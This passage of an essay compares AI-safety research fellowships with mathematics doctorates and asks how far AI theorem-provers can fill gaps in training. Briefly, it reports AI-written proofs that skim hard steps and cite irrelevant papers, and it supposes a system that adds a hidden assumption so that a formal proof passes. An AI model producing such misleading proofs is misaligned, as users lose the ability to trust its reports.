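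| Training | Weeks | Hours alone with a mentor | Total working hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, one hour a week | 10 | 10 | 400 |
| MATS, ARC's three hours a week | 10 | 30 | 400 |
| MATS with extension, one hour a week | 36 | 36 | 1,440 |
| MATS with extension, three hours a week | 36 | 108 | 1,440 |
| Doctorate, one hour a week | 200 | 200 | 8,000 |

At one hour a week, the fellow and the doctoral student both get one hour of supervision for every forty hours of work. The basic fellowship is 5% as long as the doctorate, so it provides 5% of the total supervision. An extension raises both figures to 18%.

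At ARC's higher figure of three hours a week, a fellow who stayed for the extension would spend 108 hours with a mentor, more than half of what the doctoral student gets in five years.

The doctoral figures could easily be too high or too low. A supervisor who sees students only every other week gives them 100 hours in total, and the extended ARC fellow would receive more. If two of the five years go to American-style coursework, the remaining three provide 120 hours of supervision and 4,800 hours of research. The extended ARC fellow gets almost as much supervision but less than a third of the research time.

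A newcomer to agent foundations is unlikely to have the full 400 hours for research. Dovetail estimates that people need about six weeks to learn enough of the field's concepts to see how they relate to the research problems. That leaves a full-time fellow four weeks, or 160 hours, and a half-time fellow 80 hours. Doctoral students also need time to learn their field's concepts, but six weeks is a small part of a five-year doctorate.

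People also don't always work the hours that organizers plan for. The four fellows in Dovetail's first program were paid $25 an hour and could set their own hours. They averaged about 250 hours each over three months, or roughly half-time, which was less than Altair had budgeted for. He used the savings to help pay for a four-month extension.

### Colleagues, managers and offices

Most of the conversations in which a fellow might learn something happen outside one-on-one meetings with a mentor. ARC expects a typical fellow to spend about a quarter of the week collaborating with others or learning about their research. That is about 10 hours a week, or 100 hours over the main program, compared with 10 to 30 hours of meetings with the official mentor. Fellows work in ARC's own office, and some have more than one mentor.

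Doctoral students also have colleagues and seminars, so it would be unfair to add these hours to the fellow's total and not to theirs. But a fellow's colleagues are more useful for work on alignment. Tomas can discuss probability with anyone on his corridor, but he may not know anyone there who has thought about alignment. At ARC he would be surrounded by people who have. The benefit is smaller for someone who already works near a group of alignment researchers.

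PIBBSS moved its program into the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office, in 2024. One fellow called this an improvement on working from home or in an office unrelated to alignment. Another liked being around many people who were working intensely on interesting things. PIBBSS also hired a program director that year, who organized extra sessions with researchers from elsewhere in London. The organizers still concluded that the fellows needed to be a closer group and should have more support after the program ended.

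MATS provides research managers, who help fellows plan their work and make progress while the mentor advises on the research itself. The median fellow in winter 2023–24 estimated that this help had saved them about ten productive hours. If that is right, the manager saved a fellow about as many hours as a fellow in Demski's stream spends alone with Demski, though saving time on planning is not equivalent to spending time with a good mathematician.

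Dovetail has no office, but its first fellows partly made up for this by arranging calls to read papers and a textbook on singular learning theory together. They also used an online chat server so heavily that Altair stopped following every conversation. He let each fellow choose a separate project, and later thought this had reduced collaboration and made him a less useful mentor, because the work was harder for him to follow. He admitted that he couldn't keep up with the technical side of four projects, and a weekly meeting is much less useful if the mentor has lost track of the mathematics.

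Judging by studies of doctoral supervision, the mentor's own research record probably matters too. Altair wrote in the same retrospective that he had not yet produced a result in three years of research, although he had won funding and kept being invited to workshops. Dovetail has since had a second leader, and the two planned to work with four to six others in 2026. ARC's mentors and an established mathematician like Daniel Murfet offer a fellow something different, even in the same number of hours.

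### Which programs could be a substitute

The Intensive can't replace a doctorate, because its students do no research. It takes 130 hours, perhaps about as long as one demanding graduate course, but covers many more topics.

The residency assumed that residents already knew how to do research, and six weeks would have been far too short to teach them. It suited someone like Ingrid, who already has her doctorate and would use it like a short visit to another department before a grant application.

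PIBBSS and the Iliad Fellowship are long enough for a real project, and either could give Tomas the alignment mentor his university lacks. Neither is much use as a replacement for the whole doctorate. Both admit people without the degree if they have equivalent experience, but anyone who can show that experience already has much of what a doctorate teaches.

Only the MATS theory track and Dovetail regularly take people at Marta's stage and have them do mathematical research under a mentor. Without an extension, each program lasts ten weeks, which is too short to replace a doctorate by any reasonable count of hours. An extended program might replace part of one. The longest possible stay was at Dovetail in 2025, when a fellow could hope for a year. With 40 working weeks, that would have come to 1,600 hours, one-fifth of the doctoral total. But both organizations decide on extensions only after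 admitting a fellow, and Dovetail also has to find the money, so Marta could count on only ten weeks if she turned down a doctoral place for either program.

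## Learning enough mathematics

Whether Marta could learn enough mathematics in ten weeks depends on what she wants to do with it. In singular learning theory, for example, a strong undergraduate can use the central formula, but following its proof takes several graduate courses, and improving the formula is research.

### One formula from singular learning theory

Suppose a model has parameters *w* and someone wants to fit it to *n* data points. For any setting of the parameters, let *L*ₙ(*w*) be the average loss on the data, where the loss on one data point is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. A Bayesian starts with a prior φ(*w*), which spreads belief over the possible settings, and then calculates the free energy:

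*F*ₙ = −log ∫ exp(−*n* *L*ₙ(*w*)) φ(*w*) d*w*

The integral is the probability that the model gave to all the data together, averaged over the prior. A model with lower free energy has therefore explained the data better. Nobody can calculate this integral exactly for a large neural network, but Watanabe proved that under fairly general conditions, when *n* is large,

*F*ₙ = *n* *L*ₙ(*w*₀) + λ log *n* − (*m* − 1) log log *n* + *O*ₚ(1).

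Here *w*₀ is a setting with the lowest possible expected loss on new data, so the first term measures how badly the model fits even at its best. The next two terms penalize complexity. The learning coefficient λ is a positive number that measures how fast the region of nearly optimal settings shrinks as the threshold for "nearly optimal" tightens. The multiplicity *m*, a positive whole number, adjusts that rate by a logarithmic factor. All logarithms are natural, and *O*ₚ(1) is a random remainder that, with high probability, stays bounded as *n* grows.

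Two simple models have two parameters each. The additive model predicts *y* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ plus random noise, and the product model predicts *y* = *w*₁*w*₂*x* plus noise. The product model is about the smallest possible neural network, with one weight feeding into another. If *y* is actually just noise, the additive model has exactly one optimal setting, with both weights at zero. The product model has infinitely many, because it is right whenever either weight is zero, and these settings form a cross when plotted.

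Let *K*(*w*) be the excess loss, meaning how much worse *w* does than *w*₀ on average on new data. With suitably scaled and uncorrelated inputs, *K*(*w*) = *w*₁² + *w*₂² for the additive model and *K*(*w*) = *w*₁²*w*₂² for the product model.

If both weights are picked at random between −1 and 1, the additive model's excess loss falls below a small number ε with probability πε/4, the area of a small disc divided by the area of the square. For the product model the probability is √ε (1 + ½ log(1/ε)), which is far larger. In general, this probability behaves like ε^λ (log(1/ε))^(*m* − 1), up to a constant factor, so the additive model has λ = 1 and *m* = 1, and the product model has λ = 1/2 and *m* = 2. When ε is 1/10,000, the excess loss is below ε for about 0.008% of the additive model's settings and 5.6% of the product model's.

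When *n* = 10,000, log *n* is about 9.2 and log log *n* is about 2.2. The complexity term is 9.2 for the additive model and 4.6 − 2.2 = 2.4 for the product model. Counting only parameters would give 9.2 for both models and so overstate the product model's complexity.

Using the formula like this takes calculus, basic probability and some ease with limits. For a real network, researchers estimate λ by sampling settings near the trained one, which also takes some programming.

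The proof requires much more mathematics. Watanabe gets λ and *m* from another integral, ζ(*z*) = ∫ *K*(*w*)^*z* φ(*w*) d*w*, as a function of the complex number *z*. For the product model, the integral splits into two equal factors and equals 1/(2*z* + 1)². This becomes infinite at *z* = −1/2, which gives λ = 1/2, and the exponent 2 gives *m* = 2. For the additive model, the same calculation on a disc around zero gives a multiple of 1/(*z* + 1), so λ and *m* are both 1.

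The product model was easy because its *K* is already a product of powers of the coordinates. In most networks it isn't, so Watanabe used a theorem that Heisuke Hironaka published in 1964, which guarantees a change of coordinates that turns *K* into such a product near any given point. He then had to account for randomness, because real data give *L*ₙ rather than its long-run average. To follow this, a student needs algebraic geometry, complex analysis and advanced probability, each of which normally fills at least one graduate course.

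Someone who wants to extend the formula has to work out what is in the remainder, *O*ₚ(1). One can calculate it for an idealized version of the product model, with a uniform prior and the random loss replaced by its average. At *n* = 10,000 the complexity is about 3.0, while the formula's leading terms give 2.4. The difference is a constant of about 0.8, partly offset by a correction that fades very slowly as *n* grows. For other models, these quantities depend on the prior and on the shape of the whole set of optimal settings, much of which the leading terms ignore. To find them, a mathematician has to rework the proof and keep track of everything that Watanabe was able to drop.

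### A professor's summer

Yevgeny Liokumovich worked on this problem as a PIBBSS fellow in the summer of 2024. According to PIBBSS, he derived higher-order and constant terms of the free energy and extended the Jeffreys prior to singular models. The Jeffreys prior is a standard prior that doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. It weights each setting by the square root of a determinant, which measures how sharply the model's predictions change when the parameters move. In the product model, one can always raise *w*₁ and lower *w*₂ so that the prediction stays the same, so the determinant is zero everywhere and every setting gets zero weight. Someone has to choose a replacement for the prior before anyone can prove theorems about it.

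Liokumovich was already an assistant professor, and three months would not have been enough to teach him the mathematics he used. The fellowship gave him a problem that suited the expertise he already had and put him in touch with people who wanted the answer.

That may still have been valuable. PIBBSS thinks he might not otherwise have moved into the subject, although this is the program's own judgment and nobody can check it. He planned to keep working with alignment researchers and perhaps to supervise doctoral students in AI safety. If he does supervise them, one summer will have slightly eased the shortage of qualified supervisors. But his case is a success for people like Ingrid, so Marta can't infer from it that a program would have taught her to do the same.

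### Four weeks of teaching

The Iliad Intensive does try to teach. Iliad divided the April 2026 course into 20 modules, one per day, grouped into five clusters: alignment, learning, interpretability, agency, and safety guarantees and their limits. Students spent each day on lectures, reading, discussion, coding and mathematical exercises.

The course spends one day on singular learning theory. Students learn why some parameter settings correspond to simpler networks, are introduced to the learning coefficient through shrinking volumes, as in the example above, and study the free-energy formula as an example of what the theory can do. The listed prerequisites include linear algebra, calculus, probability and information theory, but not algebraic geometry. Students who do well should be able to use the formula and read papers that rely on it, though the course doesn't try to take them through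 Watanabe's proof.

Other days contain more proofs. On the reinforcement learning day, students could choose between a coding course and a problem sheet, where they proved that some standard algorithms for learning from rewards eventually find the best policy. Another day covers AIXI, an idealized agent with unlimited computing power, through exercises that build up to the main theorems about it. The module on debate, in which two AI systems argue before a weaker judge, includes proofs about how hard a problem the judge could settle this way.

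The Intensive's 130 hours are about equal to one graduate mathematics course, assuming that a course has three hours of lectures and six hours of problem sets a week for 14 weeks, or 126 hours in total. A first-year doctoral student who takes six such courses does 756 hours of work, almost six times as much as in the Intensive, and many American students take a second year of courses.

Students also gain different kinds of knowledge from these hours. A graduate student might spend all 126 hours on algebraic geometry and realize in week nine that they had misunderstood a definition from week two. The Intensive has 6.5 hours for each subject, so a student who gets stuck on the learning coefficient one day has to start on the dynamics of training the next morning. This schedule is a sensible way to show mathematicians what the field contains so they can choose where to go deeper, and Ingrid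 would probably gain a lot from it.

Participants in April mostly liked the course and recommended it, though some found the teaching uneven or weren't convinced by the choice of topics. Iliad has since published the lecture notes, exercises with solutions and other materials, to which about 20 people contributed. Marta could work through them at home and spend a month on the material from the one day that matters most for her. She would cover the same mathematics, but without the lecturers and other students.

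### What Dovetail's fellows produced

The four fellows in Dovetail's first fellowship already knew a good deal of mathematics but were new to the field. In roughly 1,000 paid hours, at a cost of about $24,000, they wrote four explanations of existing research, two posts with small original results and two opinion posts, but no papers.

Altair's estimate that it takes three months to bring people into the field agrees with Dovetail's other estimate of six weeks, because the fellows worked roughly half-time. Their 250 hours each come to just over six full-time weeks.

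The fellows spent those 250 hours, nearly twice the length of the Intensive, reading about natural abstractions, a new theory of causality, and singular learning theory, and getting used to the field's way of asking questions. They weren't catching up on the graduate curriculum, and someone who also had to learn measure theory would have needed much longer. Altair is working through the graduate mathematics curriculum informally and thinks it is going well. A person can do this without enrolling anywhere, but not as a side project within a ten-week program.

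The four explanations deserve more credit than the lack of papers suggests. Altair encourages fellows to write them because people who try to explain a theorem soon discover which parts they don't understand. He admits that this takes time away from new results. A doctoral qualifying examination has much the same purpose, but an examiner will notice gaps the student has missed, while readers of a published post may not point them out.

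Later fellows have produced similar work. When the fellows who started in November 2025 introduced themselves online, a physics undergraduate had almost finished an explanation of computational mechanics. Another fellow was writing a digest of the theorems that connect preferences, utility and rewards. A student of mathematics and computer science had a brief report on when a machine with finitely many states can describe an agent's behavior, with definitions, toy examples and what he called "some light lemmas". Santiago Cifuentes was trying to extend earlier results about which agents must contain a model of the world. Two others were working on more conceptual questions about world models and natural abstractions.

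These were descriptions of unfinished projects, and some may have gone further since. An undergraduate who can explain computational mechanics to strangers has learned real mathematics in a few months. That is good evidence that a short program can teach people to understand and use existing theory, but there is much less evidence that it can prepare them to extend it.

### Can AI systems supply the missing mathematics?

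An applicant asked Iliad whether a physics degree and some proof-based courses would be enough. Someone, apparently an organizer, replied, "Yes sufficient! Claude can fill in the rest", and added a smiley. Claude is Anthropic's AI model. The claim deserves a serious answer despite the smiley, because a fellow who could get any missing proof from an AI system might not need years of graduate training.

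First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, tests how well AI systems can prove mathematical statements. Contributors submit questions from their own work whose answers they have found but not yet published, so a system can't look them up. The project has released three batches of ten problems in 2026.

The February batch was informal. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, the organizers' own trials with publicly available models produced confident proofs of all ten statements, but only two were correct. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) estimates that at least five of an internal model's ten attempts were probably correct. The model had some help from OpenAI staff, who sometimes suggested that it retry a promising strategy and, for some problems, picked the best of several attempts.

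The organizers ran the June tests themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that four systems worked for up to 24 hours without human help, and about 30 experts then graded the anonymous solutions as they would for a journal. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system gave an acceptable proof. One system solved a problem about random heat flow with an approach that differed from the human one and impressed the referees. On a problem in metric geometry, no system made substantial progress.

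In October, First Proof (2026) reported that the best system had solved nine of the ten problems, and that each of the ten had been solved by at least one system if one ignores poor writing and citations. The best system was ProofCouncil, an academic team's software, which calls several models many times and has them check each other's work. It used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (First Proof, *Third Batch*, 2026).

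| Batch | Longest human proof | Who ran the systems | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 5 pages | The entrants | At least five of ten, by OpenAI's own estimate |
| June 2026 | 8 pages | The organizers | Seven of ten |
| October 2026 | 12 pages | The organizers | Nine of ten |

The problems change each time, so these scores don't measure progress exactly. (*AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) gives the best system's June score as "six or seven", but the October announcement implies seven.) Still, the problems came from working researchers, and the permitted proof length increased as the scores rose.

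A fellow can afford to use these systems. ProofCouncil cost $1,888 to run on the October batch, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which solved seven problems with a single query for each, cost $36. A MATS fellow's monthly computing budget of $8,000 would pay for about 40 problems at ProofCouncil's price. Systems that anyone can download are much weaker. The one First Proof tested cost about $2,000 to run and made major errors in every solution.

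On October 6, OpenAI claimed much more in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which announced an unreleased model's results on open problems across mathematics. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to the model and published 722 manuscripts on 372 of them. It claimed full solutions for 63% of those 372, or about 234 problems, which would be 6% of the number it posed. One manuscript rules out a large part of the region in which the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers, could fail.

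Mathematicians found mistakes almost at once. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Only 42% of the main results came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI also said that the model had produced nearly every paper from a single prompt. But the mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that people should treat such claims as unverified until others can try the model, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

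Later, on October 26, OpenAI announced a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension and a disproof of a widely held hypothesis about how fast algorithms can be. It also said its model had solved half of a famous problem about the mathematics of particle physics, but it kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of physicists examined it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

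The October First Proof results change what a fellow needs, even if we heavily discount the unchecked claims. Someone who can precisely state a lemma that has a proof of about ten pages has a good chance of getting that proof from a machine within a day. In the free-energy example, a current system could plausibly work out the constant term for a given *K* and prior, which would once have required a specialist.

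### Finding the right statement

In all of these tests, someone gave the system a statement to prove. Abouzaid and colleagues point out that finding good conjectures and definitions is at least as important as proving things. They say they have no concrete proposal for measuring whether AI systems can do this.

One of their June problems shows the difference. The topologist Sucharit Sarkar asked whether a certain space, built from a string of symbols, can always shrink to a point. He wrote beforehand that the novelty lay in the definition of the space, and that its properties were fairly easy to deduce once one understood the definition. By his own account, he had done the harder part before any AI system was given the problem.

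The systems also did best when a problem resembled a solved one. Richard Schwartz had worked on and off for about four years on a conjecture about the shortest strip of paper that can be twisted into a Möbius band. For First Proof, he restated the problem so that his published theorem no longer applied directly. Three systems solved the new version, all by translating his old proof. A fellow in singular learning theory can often find a similar solved problem in algebraic geometry or statistics, but a fellow in agent foundations usually can't, because that field hasn't agreed on its definitions.

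AI systems may also be able to do some of this work. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the specific questions that the October manuscripts answer, and they suspect that the model generated them. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), OpenAI didn't respond when Scientific American asked. If the mathematicians are right, the model can at least generate questions that specialists find plausible. Deciding what should count as trust between two learning processes is a different task, since a wrong definition can lead to theorems that are correct but not useful.

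### Knowing whether the proof is right

A fellow who receives a proof still has to decide whether to believe it. The June referees noticed that AI solutions tended to explain the routine parts of an argument in great detail and the hardest steps only superficially. Some justified a key point by "standard arguments", and others cited papers that didn't contain the result. A reader who knows the subject will check those places closely, but one who doesn't may be reassured by the detail elsewhere.

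Experts can be fooled as well. OpenAI's researchers first thought their model's solution to the second February problem was probably correct, but changed their minds after the organizers and other mathematicians looked at it. After the October release, a mathematician wrote in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague couldn't make sense of the manuscript on one of his favorite problems. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of the manuscripts and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof.

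Lean could remove much of this difficulty, and it has become far cheaper to use. During his first fellowship, Altair tried to hire contractors to write up two theorems about control in Lean, but gave up because it looked far too expensive. In September 2026, Anthropic's AI agents translated the whole proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days. By November they could do it in 30 hours, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Experts accepted the translation. Altair's two theorems would presumably be a small job now.

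But Lean only guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement. Someone has to check that this statement means what it is supposed to mean. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code for OpenAI's solution to another famous problem, about fluid flow, doesn't correspond to the written paper. Their study appeared four weeks after OpenAI released the closely watched solution. Hansen thinks the code does accurately reflect a solution, though not the one in the paper, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

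This check is fairly easy for the result on the Riemann hypothesis. Leech and colleagues explain that the formal statement takes up nine lines, because Lean's standard library already defines the function involved. But no library has an agreed definition of an agent or a goal. A fellow in agent foundations has to write those definitions, and Lean will accept a definition even if it is useless.

The same problem can arise in singular learning theory. Suppose a fellow asks for a formal proof of the free-energy formula, and the system adds a harmless-looking assumption that a certain matrix is always invertible. The proof passes, with λ equal to half the number of parameters. The verified theorem covers the additive model but excludes the product model and practically every neural network. Anyone who has worked through Watanabe's proof would spot the assumption immediately, but someone who has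 only learned to use the formula might not.

AI systems might also help people learn the mathematics. Ernest Ryu, then a specialist in optimization at UCLA, used ChatGPT to prepare lectures and found that it sometimes caught his errors or suggested simpler proofs. He later used it to settle a question that had been open for 42 years. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, he explains that the model kept giving him wrong proofs with useful steps in them, so he "had to play the role of the verifier". He needed about 12 hours to prove a simplified version and a few more days for the rest. The models have improved a lot since then, but his expertise let him keep the good steps and discard the others.

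This suggests that AI systems currently do more for Ingrid than for Marta. Ingrid can hand over the calculations and spend her time on definitions, and she will usually notice when something is wrong. Marta can now get proofs she couldn't have found herself, but she has less reason to practice finding them, and most mathematicians learned to distrust other people's proofs by writing their own. Perhaps she could learn that by analyzing machine-made proofs instead. Until someone has tried this with a group of students, she would be wise to spend part of her ten weeks proving things an AI system could prove for her.

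## Learning to choose problems

If AI systems can prove many of the lemmas a fellow needs, more of the fellow's contribution is deciding which lemmas are worth proving. Much of this judgment, which researchers often call taste, consists of five steps that a person can practice: noticing a gap in what people know, stating it formally, guessing whether the resulting question is tractable, deciding whether an answer would matter, and dropping the question in time if it was a bad choice.

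### An invented problem about trust

Suppose Marta joins a mentorship stream that studies when one learning process should trust another. She has read several results on how to measure a forecaster's accuracy, but none on when someone who can't check the forecasts should rely on them.

To state it formally, she imagines a process A that wants to know whether some action is safe, and a process B that reports a probability *Q* that it is. Let *X* be 1 if the action is safe and 0 if it isn't. Marta proposes that A trusts B if

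E[*X* | *Q*] = *Q*,

where E is the expectation under A's own beliefs. In other words, if B reports 90%, A's probability becomes 90% too.

She guesses that she can easily prove something about this definition, namely that A should expect to do better with B's report than with its own earlier estimate, *p* = E[*X*]. She is right, and the proof takes one line:

E[(*X* − *p*)²] = E[(*X* − *Q*)²] + Var(*Q*).

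The left side is A's expected squared error without B. The first term on the right is A's error if it adopts B's report, so B's help reduces the error by the variance of *Q*. If B reports 90% half the time and 10% the other half, A's expected error falls from 0.25 to 0.09.

Then she asks whether this matters. Suppose B reports that each of 1,000 actions is 90% likely to be safe, and 900 of them are. For an action picked at random, B's reports meet the definition exactly. But if 50 of the actions could kill people, all 50 might be among the 100 unsafe ones. The theorem is correct, but under this definition A can trust an adviser that rates every potentially lethal action as 90% likely to be safe when none of them is.

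Marta can repair the definition by requiring E[*X* | *Q*, *S*] = *Q*, where *S* measures how much is at stake. Her proof still works within each level of stakes. But A now has to believe that B is reliable on rare and dangerous questions, where A has almost no record to learn from. This returns Marta to roughly her original question of how a reasoner with limited abilities could justifiably come to believe that.

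All this might take her two days. She could go on with her repaired definition or abandon it for a different one, and she can't work out which to do from what she has proved.

### What fits into ten weeks

In ten weeks, a fellow can notice gaps, write definitions and guess at proofs many times, and a mentor can correct the mistakes within days. Demski or someone like him could probably find the counterexample about high stakes in a few minutes. After seeing a few such counterexamples, a fellow starts to look for them unprompted.

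Deciding whether an answer would matter is harder to practice, because in agent foundations nobody can yet check that decision against real-world results. The fellow mostly learns to predict what the mentor will think, which is worth learning from a good mentor but isn't quite the same skill as judging what matters.

Learning to drop a problem takes longest. Suppose there is a 50% chance that Marta's question has an answer within her reach, and that if it does, finding it is equally likely to take any whole number of weeks from one to 20. She settles on the question at the end of week 2 and works on it for the remaining eight weeks without success. The chance that an answer is within reach is now

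(0.5 × 12/20) / (0.5 × 12/20 + 0.5) = 0.375.

After eight weeks of failure, a participant's estimate that she chose a good problem has fallen only from 50% to about 38%, so she leaves the program not knowing whether she chose badly. If she could continue for ten more weeks and still found nothing, her estimate would fall to 9%.

If any answer would take at most four weeks to find, as it might for a small experiment on a neural network, three weeks of failure would reduce the chance of finding one from 50% to 20%. She could then drop the question and start another before the program ended. The numbers are made up, but the example is another reason to expect short programs to work better for singular learning theory and computational mechanics than for agent foundations.

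People also need to make this decision more than once. To learn when to give up, Marta would have to drop some problems, persist with others, and find out much later whether somebody solved the ones she dropped. A six-month extension might give her time for one or two such decisions. A doctoral student with three or four years for research can make several, though some of the results still won't be known by graduation.

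### Who sets the project

Doctoral students usually start with a problem their supervisor gives them and gradually begin choosing their own. A ten-week program doesn't have time for that transition, so its mentors have to decide how much freedom to give participants from the start.

Demski's theory stream at MATS gives fellows some choice of topic within his own area. He explains the current state of his research, asks which topics interest the fellows, and aims to settle on one by week 2. Those two weeks are a fifth of the program, which seems reasonable if the fellow has a real say in the choice.

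ARC pairs each fellow with a mentor who suits their skills and interests, and the two agree on a project that fits ARC's research goals and the fellow's preferences. ARC has usually already identified the research gap and decided that it matters, so the fellow gets less practice at either. But most fellows work on multiple projects, and some have multiple mentors. Someone who sees three small projects succeed or fail probably learns more about when to stop working on a problem than someone who spends ten weeks on one large project.

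Paul Riechers and Adam Shai, who mentor the stream on belief states, first teach fellows the background theory in person. They then want "relatively autonomous" researchers who will lead a relevant project of their choice. Their ideal fellow works fast and has substantial experience in research or engineering, such as a doctorate in any field. This gives the most freedom to people who have already learned how to use it, so it suits Ingrid much better than Marta. A stream on AI welfare is also aimed at applicants who arrive with their own ideas.

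Dovetail's first fellows also chose their own projects. Altair later thought that some would have been equally happy with a different project, so he could have had more of them work together. He also wished he had asked everyone to present their project to the others a few weeks in, since the weekly group meetings were mostly check-ins. A presentation takes little time and helps test a choice of problem, because colleagues who understand the problem may ask why its answer would be useful.

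A fellow is more likely to finish something if a mentor assigns the project. For Tomas, who already chooses problems with his supervisor in probability, an assigned alignment problem might be a good use of a summer. Marta has had much less practice choosing problems, so with an assigned project she could finish her fellowship with a sound theorem and still not know how to find the next question.

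### Connectors, iterators and amplifiers

MATS has studied which kinds of researchers the field wants. For *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), yams, Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 senior figures in AI safety, including researchers, heads of organizations and funders, and distinguished three rough types of researcher.

Connectors are strong conceptual thinkers who link theory with experimental work. They use their own models of the problem to decide what to work on. Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, is one example. Iterators are experimentalists who learn quickly from one result to the next. Amplifiers know enough to do research but are most useful as managers and communicators. The table shows which types each kind of employer wanted most, using funders' views for independent research.

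| Where | First priority | Second priority |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at the largest AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organizations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Technical organizations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

Small organizations rarely wanted another connector because their founder was usually one already, and they needed people to carry out the founder's ideas. Funders said they had enough talented applicants but would rather see proposals in a few established directions than in many new ones. Universities also mainly wanted iterators, though they valued connectors more than the companies and small organizations did.

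This is discouraging for somebody who wants to learn to choose fundamental problems, and pure theorists are in a worse position than the table suggests. Most connectors in this sense can design and run experiments, and yams and colleagues say in a footnote that they see few opportunities for theoretical work that isn't about current kinds of AI.

One reader, Jamie, objected that asking organizations how many connectors they need is like asking a company how many CEOs it wants. This is a good objection, because interviews with existing employers can't measure how much the field would gain from a new agenda that none of them is pursuing. Someone replied on behalf of the report's team that it had deliberately said little about the people needed to found new organizations.

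Demand may also be changing. In late 2025, MATS did 23 more interviews and found that employers still preferred iterators. But most of the technical organizations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems take over more of the routine experimental work. MATS hasn't formally checked how well its 2024 findings held up, so Marta shouldn't plan a career around this forecast.

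In the 2024 report, yams and colleagues also acknowledge that ten weeks can teach little. The skills to contribute meaningfully usually take years to develop, they write, so MATS relies heavily on finding people who are already "90 percent of the way there". Connectors need particularly long because they develop by arguing with many experienced people, most of whom are busy. For connectors, the report recommends treating MATS as a residency rather than a bootcamp and not judging them by what they produce in the short term.

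### Whether a doctorate trains the wrong taste

The report started a long argument on LessWrong about where such people should go instead. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an alignment researcher who posts as tsvibt, thought the field most needed new ideas from outside its current approaches. He wanted funders to support talented newcomers to spend three years thinking about the problem from scratch, with little evaluation.

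Ryan Kidd of MATS, who managed the report, replied that this sounded a lot like "fund more exploratory AI safety PhDs". A doctoral student typically has funding for three to five years. Kidd suggested that a student with a hands-off supervisor could try two or more ambitious agendas in that time, and could work alongside other safety researchers in shared offices in cities such as Berkeley and London.

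Benson-Tilsen thought this would only work for students who could ignore the opinions of everyone around them, including their funders and supervisors. Supervisors want their students to publish work that other academics recognize, and he didn't think academia had any journals or conferences aimed at the core problems of alignment. He also objected to a doctoral fellowship that asked applicants for a technical specification of their research, because nobody can yet write one for the kind of idea he hoped to fund. He knew roughly a dozen of the professors on one list of those interested in AI safety, at least slightly, and guessed that one or two of them would really support an exploratory student.

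Another commenter, apparently Joe Collman, argued that a doctorate might do harm, because students who develop their taste by learning what they can publish may become very good at choosing the wrong problems. He suggested that, of a list of 213 concrete research problems, perhaps five or ten could lead to real progress on the fundamental ones. He thought researchers have an incentive to publish an experiment on some local pattern even when it would be better to investigate what causes the pattern.

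He was less worried about mathematics than about machine learning. He thought a doctorate could be worthwhile if it offered deep expertise in a relevant field and freedom from pressure to publish. He expected that combination to be rare in any field, but less so outside machine learning. Benson-Tilsen broadly agreed and named probability, information theory, logic and the philosophy of mind as subjects where a student might do useful related work.

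The difference is plausible, but mathematics departments have incentives too. A machine-learning supervisor might tell Marta to measure how well current models' reported probabilities match the facts, because she could publish that within months. A supervisor in probability might find her theorem about trust too easy and suggest extending it to infinitely many events. The extension could make a respectable thesis chapter without addressing the problem of rare and dangerous cases. She would probably have more time to think in the mathematics department, but she might spend it proving a harder theorem instead of improving the definition, which needed more work.

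None of this favors a ten-week program, which also has a deadline and a dominant mentor. MATS expects theory fellows to produce something concrete by the end, even though it warned in its 2024 report against judging connectors on short-term output. Fellows also have good reason to please a mentor whose recommendation may decide their next job. In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, tsvibt warns newcomers to assume that they already defer to other people on many important questions. A fellow who picks a topic in the first two weeks and spends all ten with one mentor has little chance to do anything but defer.

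The critics of the doctorate also thought a few months weren't enough. Refine, a program of about three months, tried in 2022 to help people start new alignment agendas. Benson-Tilsen thought such work took ten times as long to get going, and Collman called the program clearly too short. Ten times as long would be about two and a half years, which is much closer to a doctorate than to any of the fellowships.

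Both sides wanted to give people years of protected time and mainly disagreed about who should supervise them. Kidd doubted that stipends would work without mentorship or useful feedback, while Benson-Tilsen feared that the available mentors would steer people back toward existing approaches. I think Kidd is right about most newcomers, including Marta. A good mentor would have quickly caught what went wrong in the trust example, but a beginner working alone could have lost months to it. Benson-Tilsen's worry is still a good reason for doctoral students like Tomas to agree with a supervisor in advance on how much freedom they will have and how many papers they must publish.

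### Attempts to measure judgment

The argument rests on opinion, because nobody seems to have measured whether either route improves people's choice of problems. MATS has come closest, with a test of research taste that it used to select experimental fellows for summer 2026. The test was a structured exercise in which applicants evaluated a hypothetical research direction. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* compares the scores of 393 applicants with the decisions of the streams, each of which ranked the applicants it might accept.

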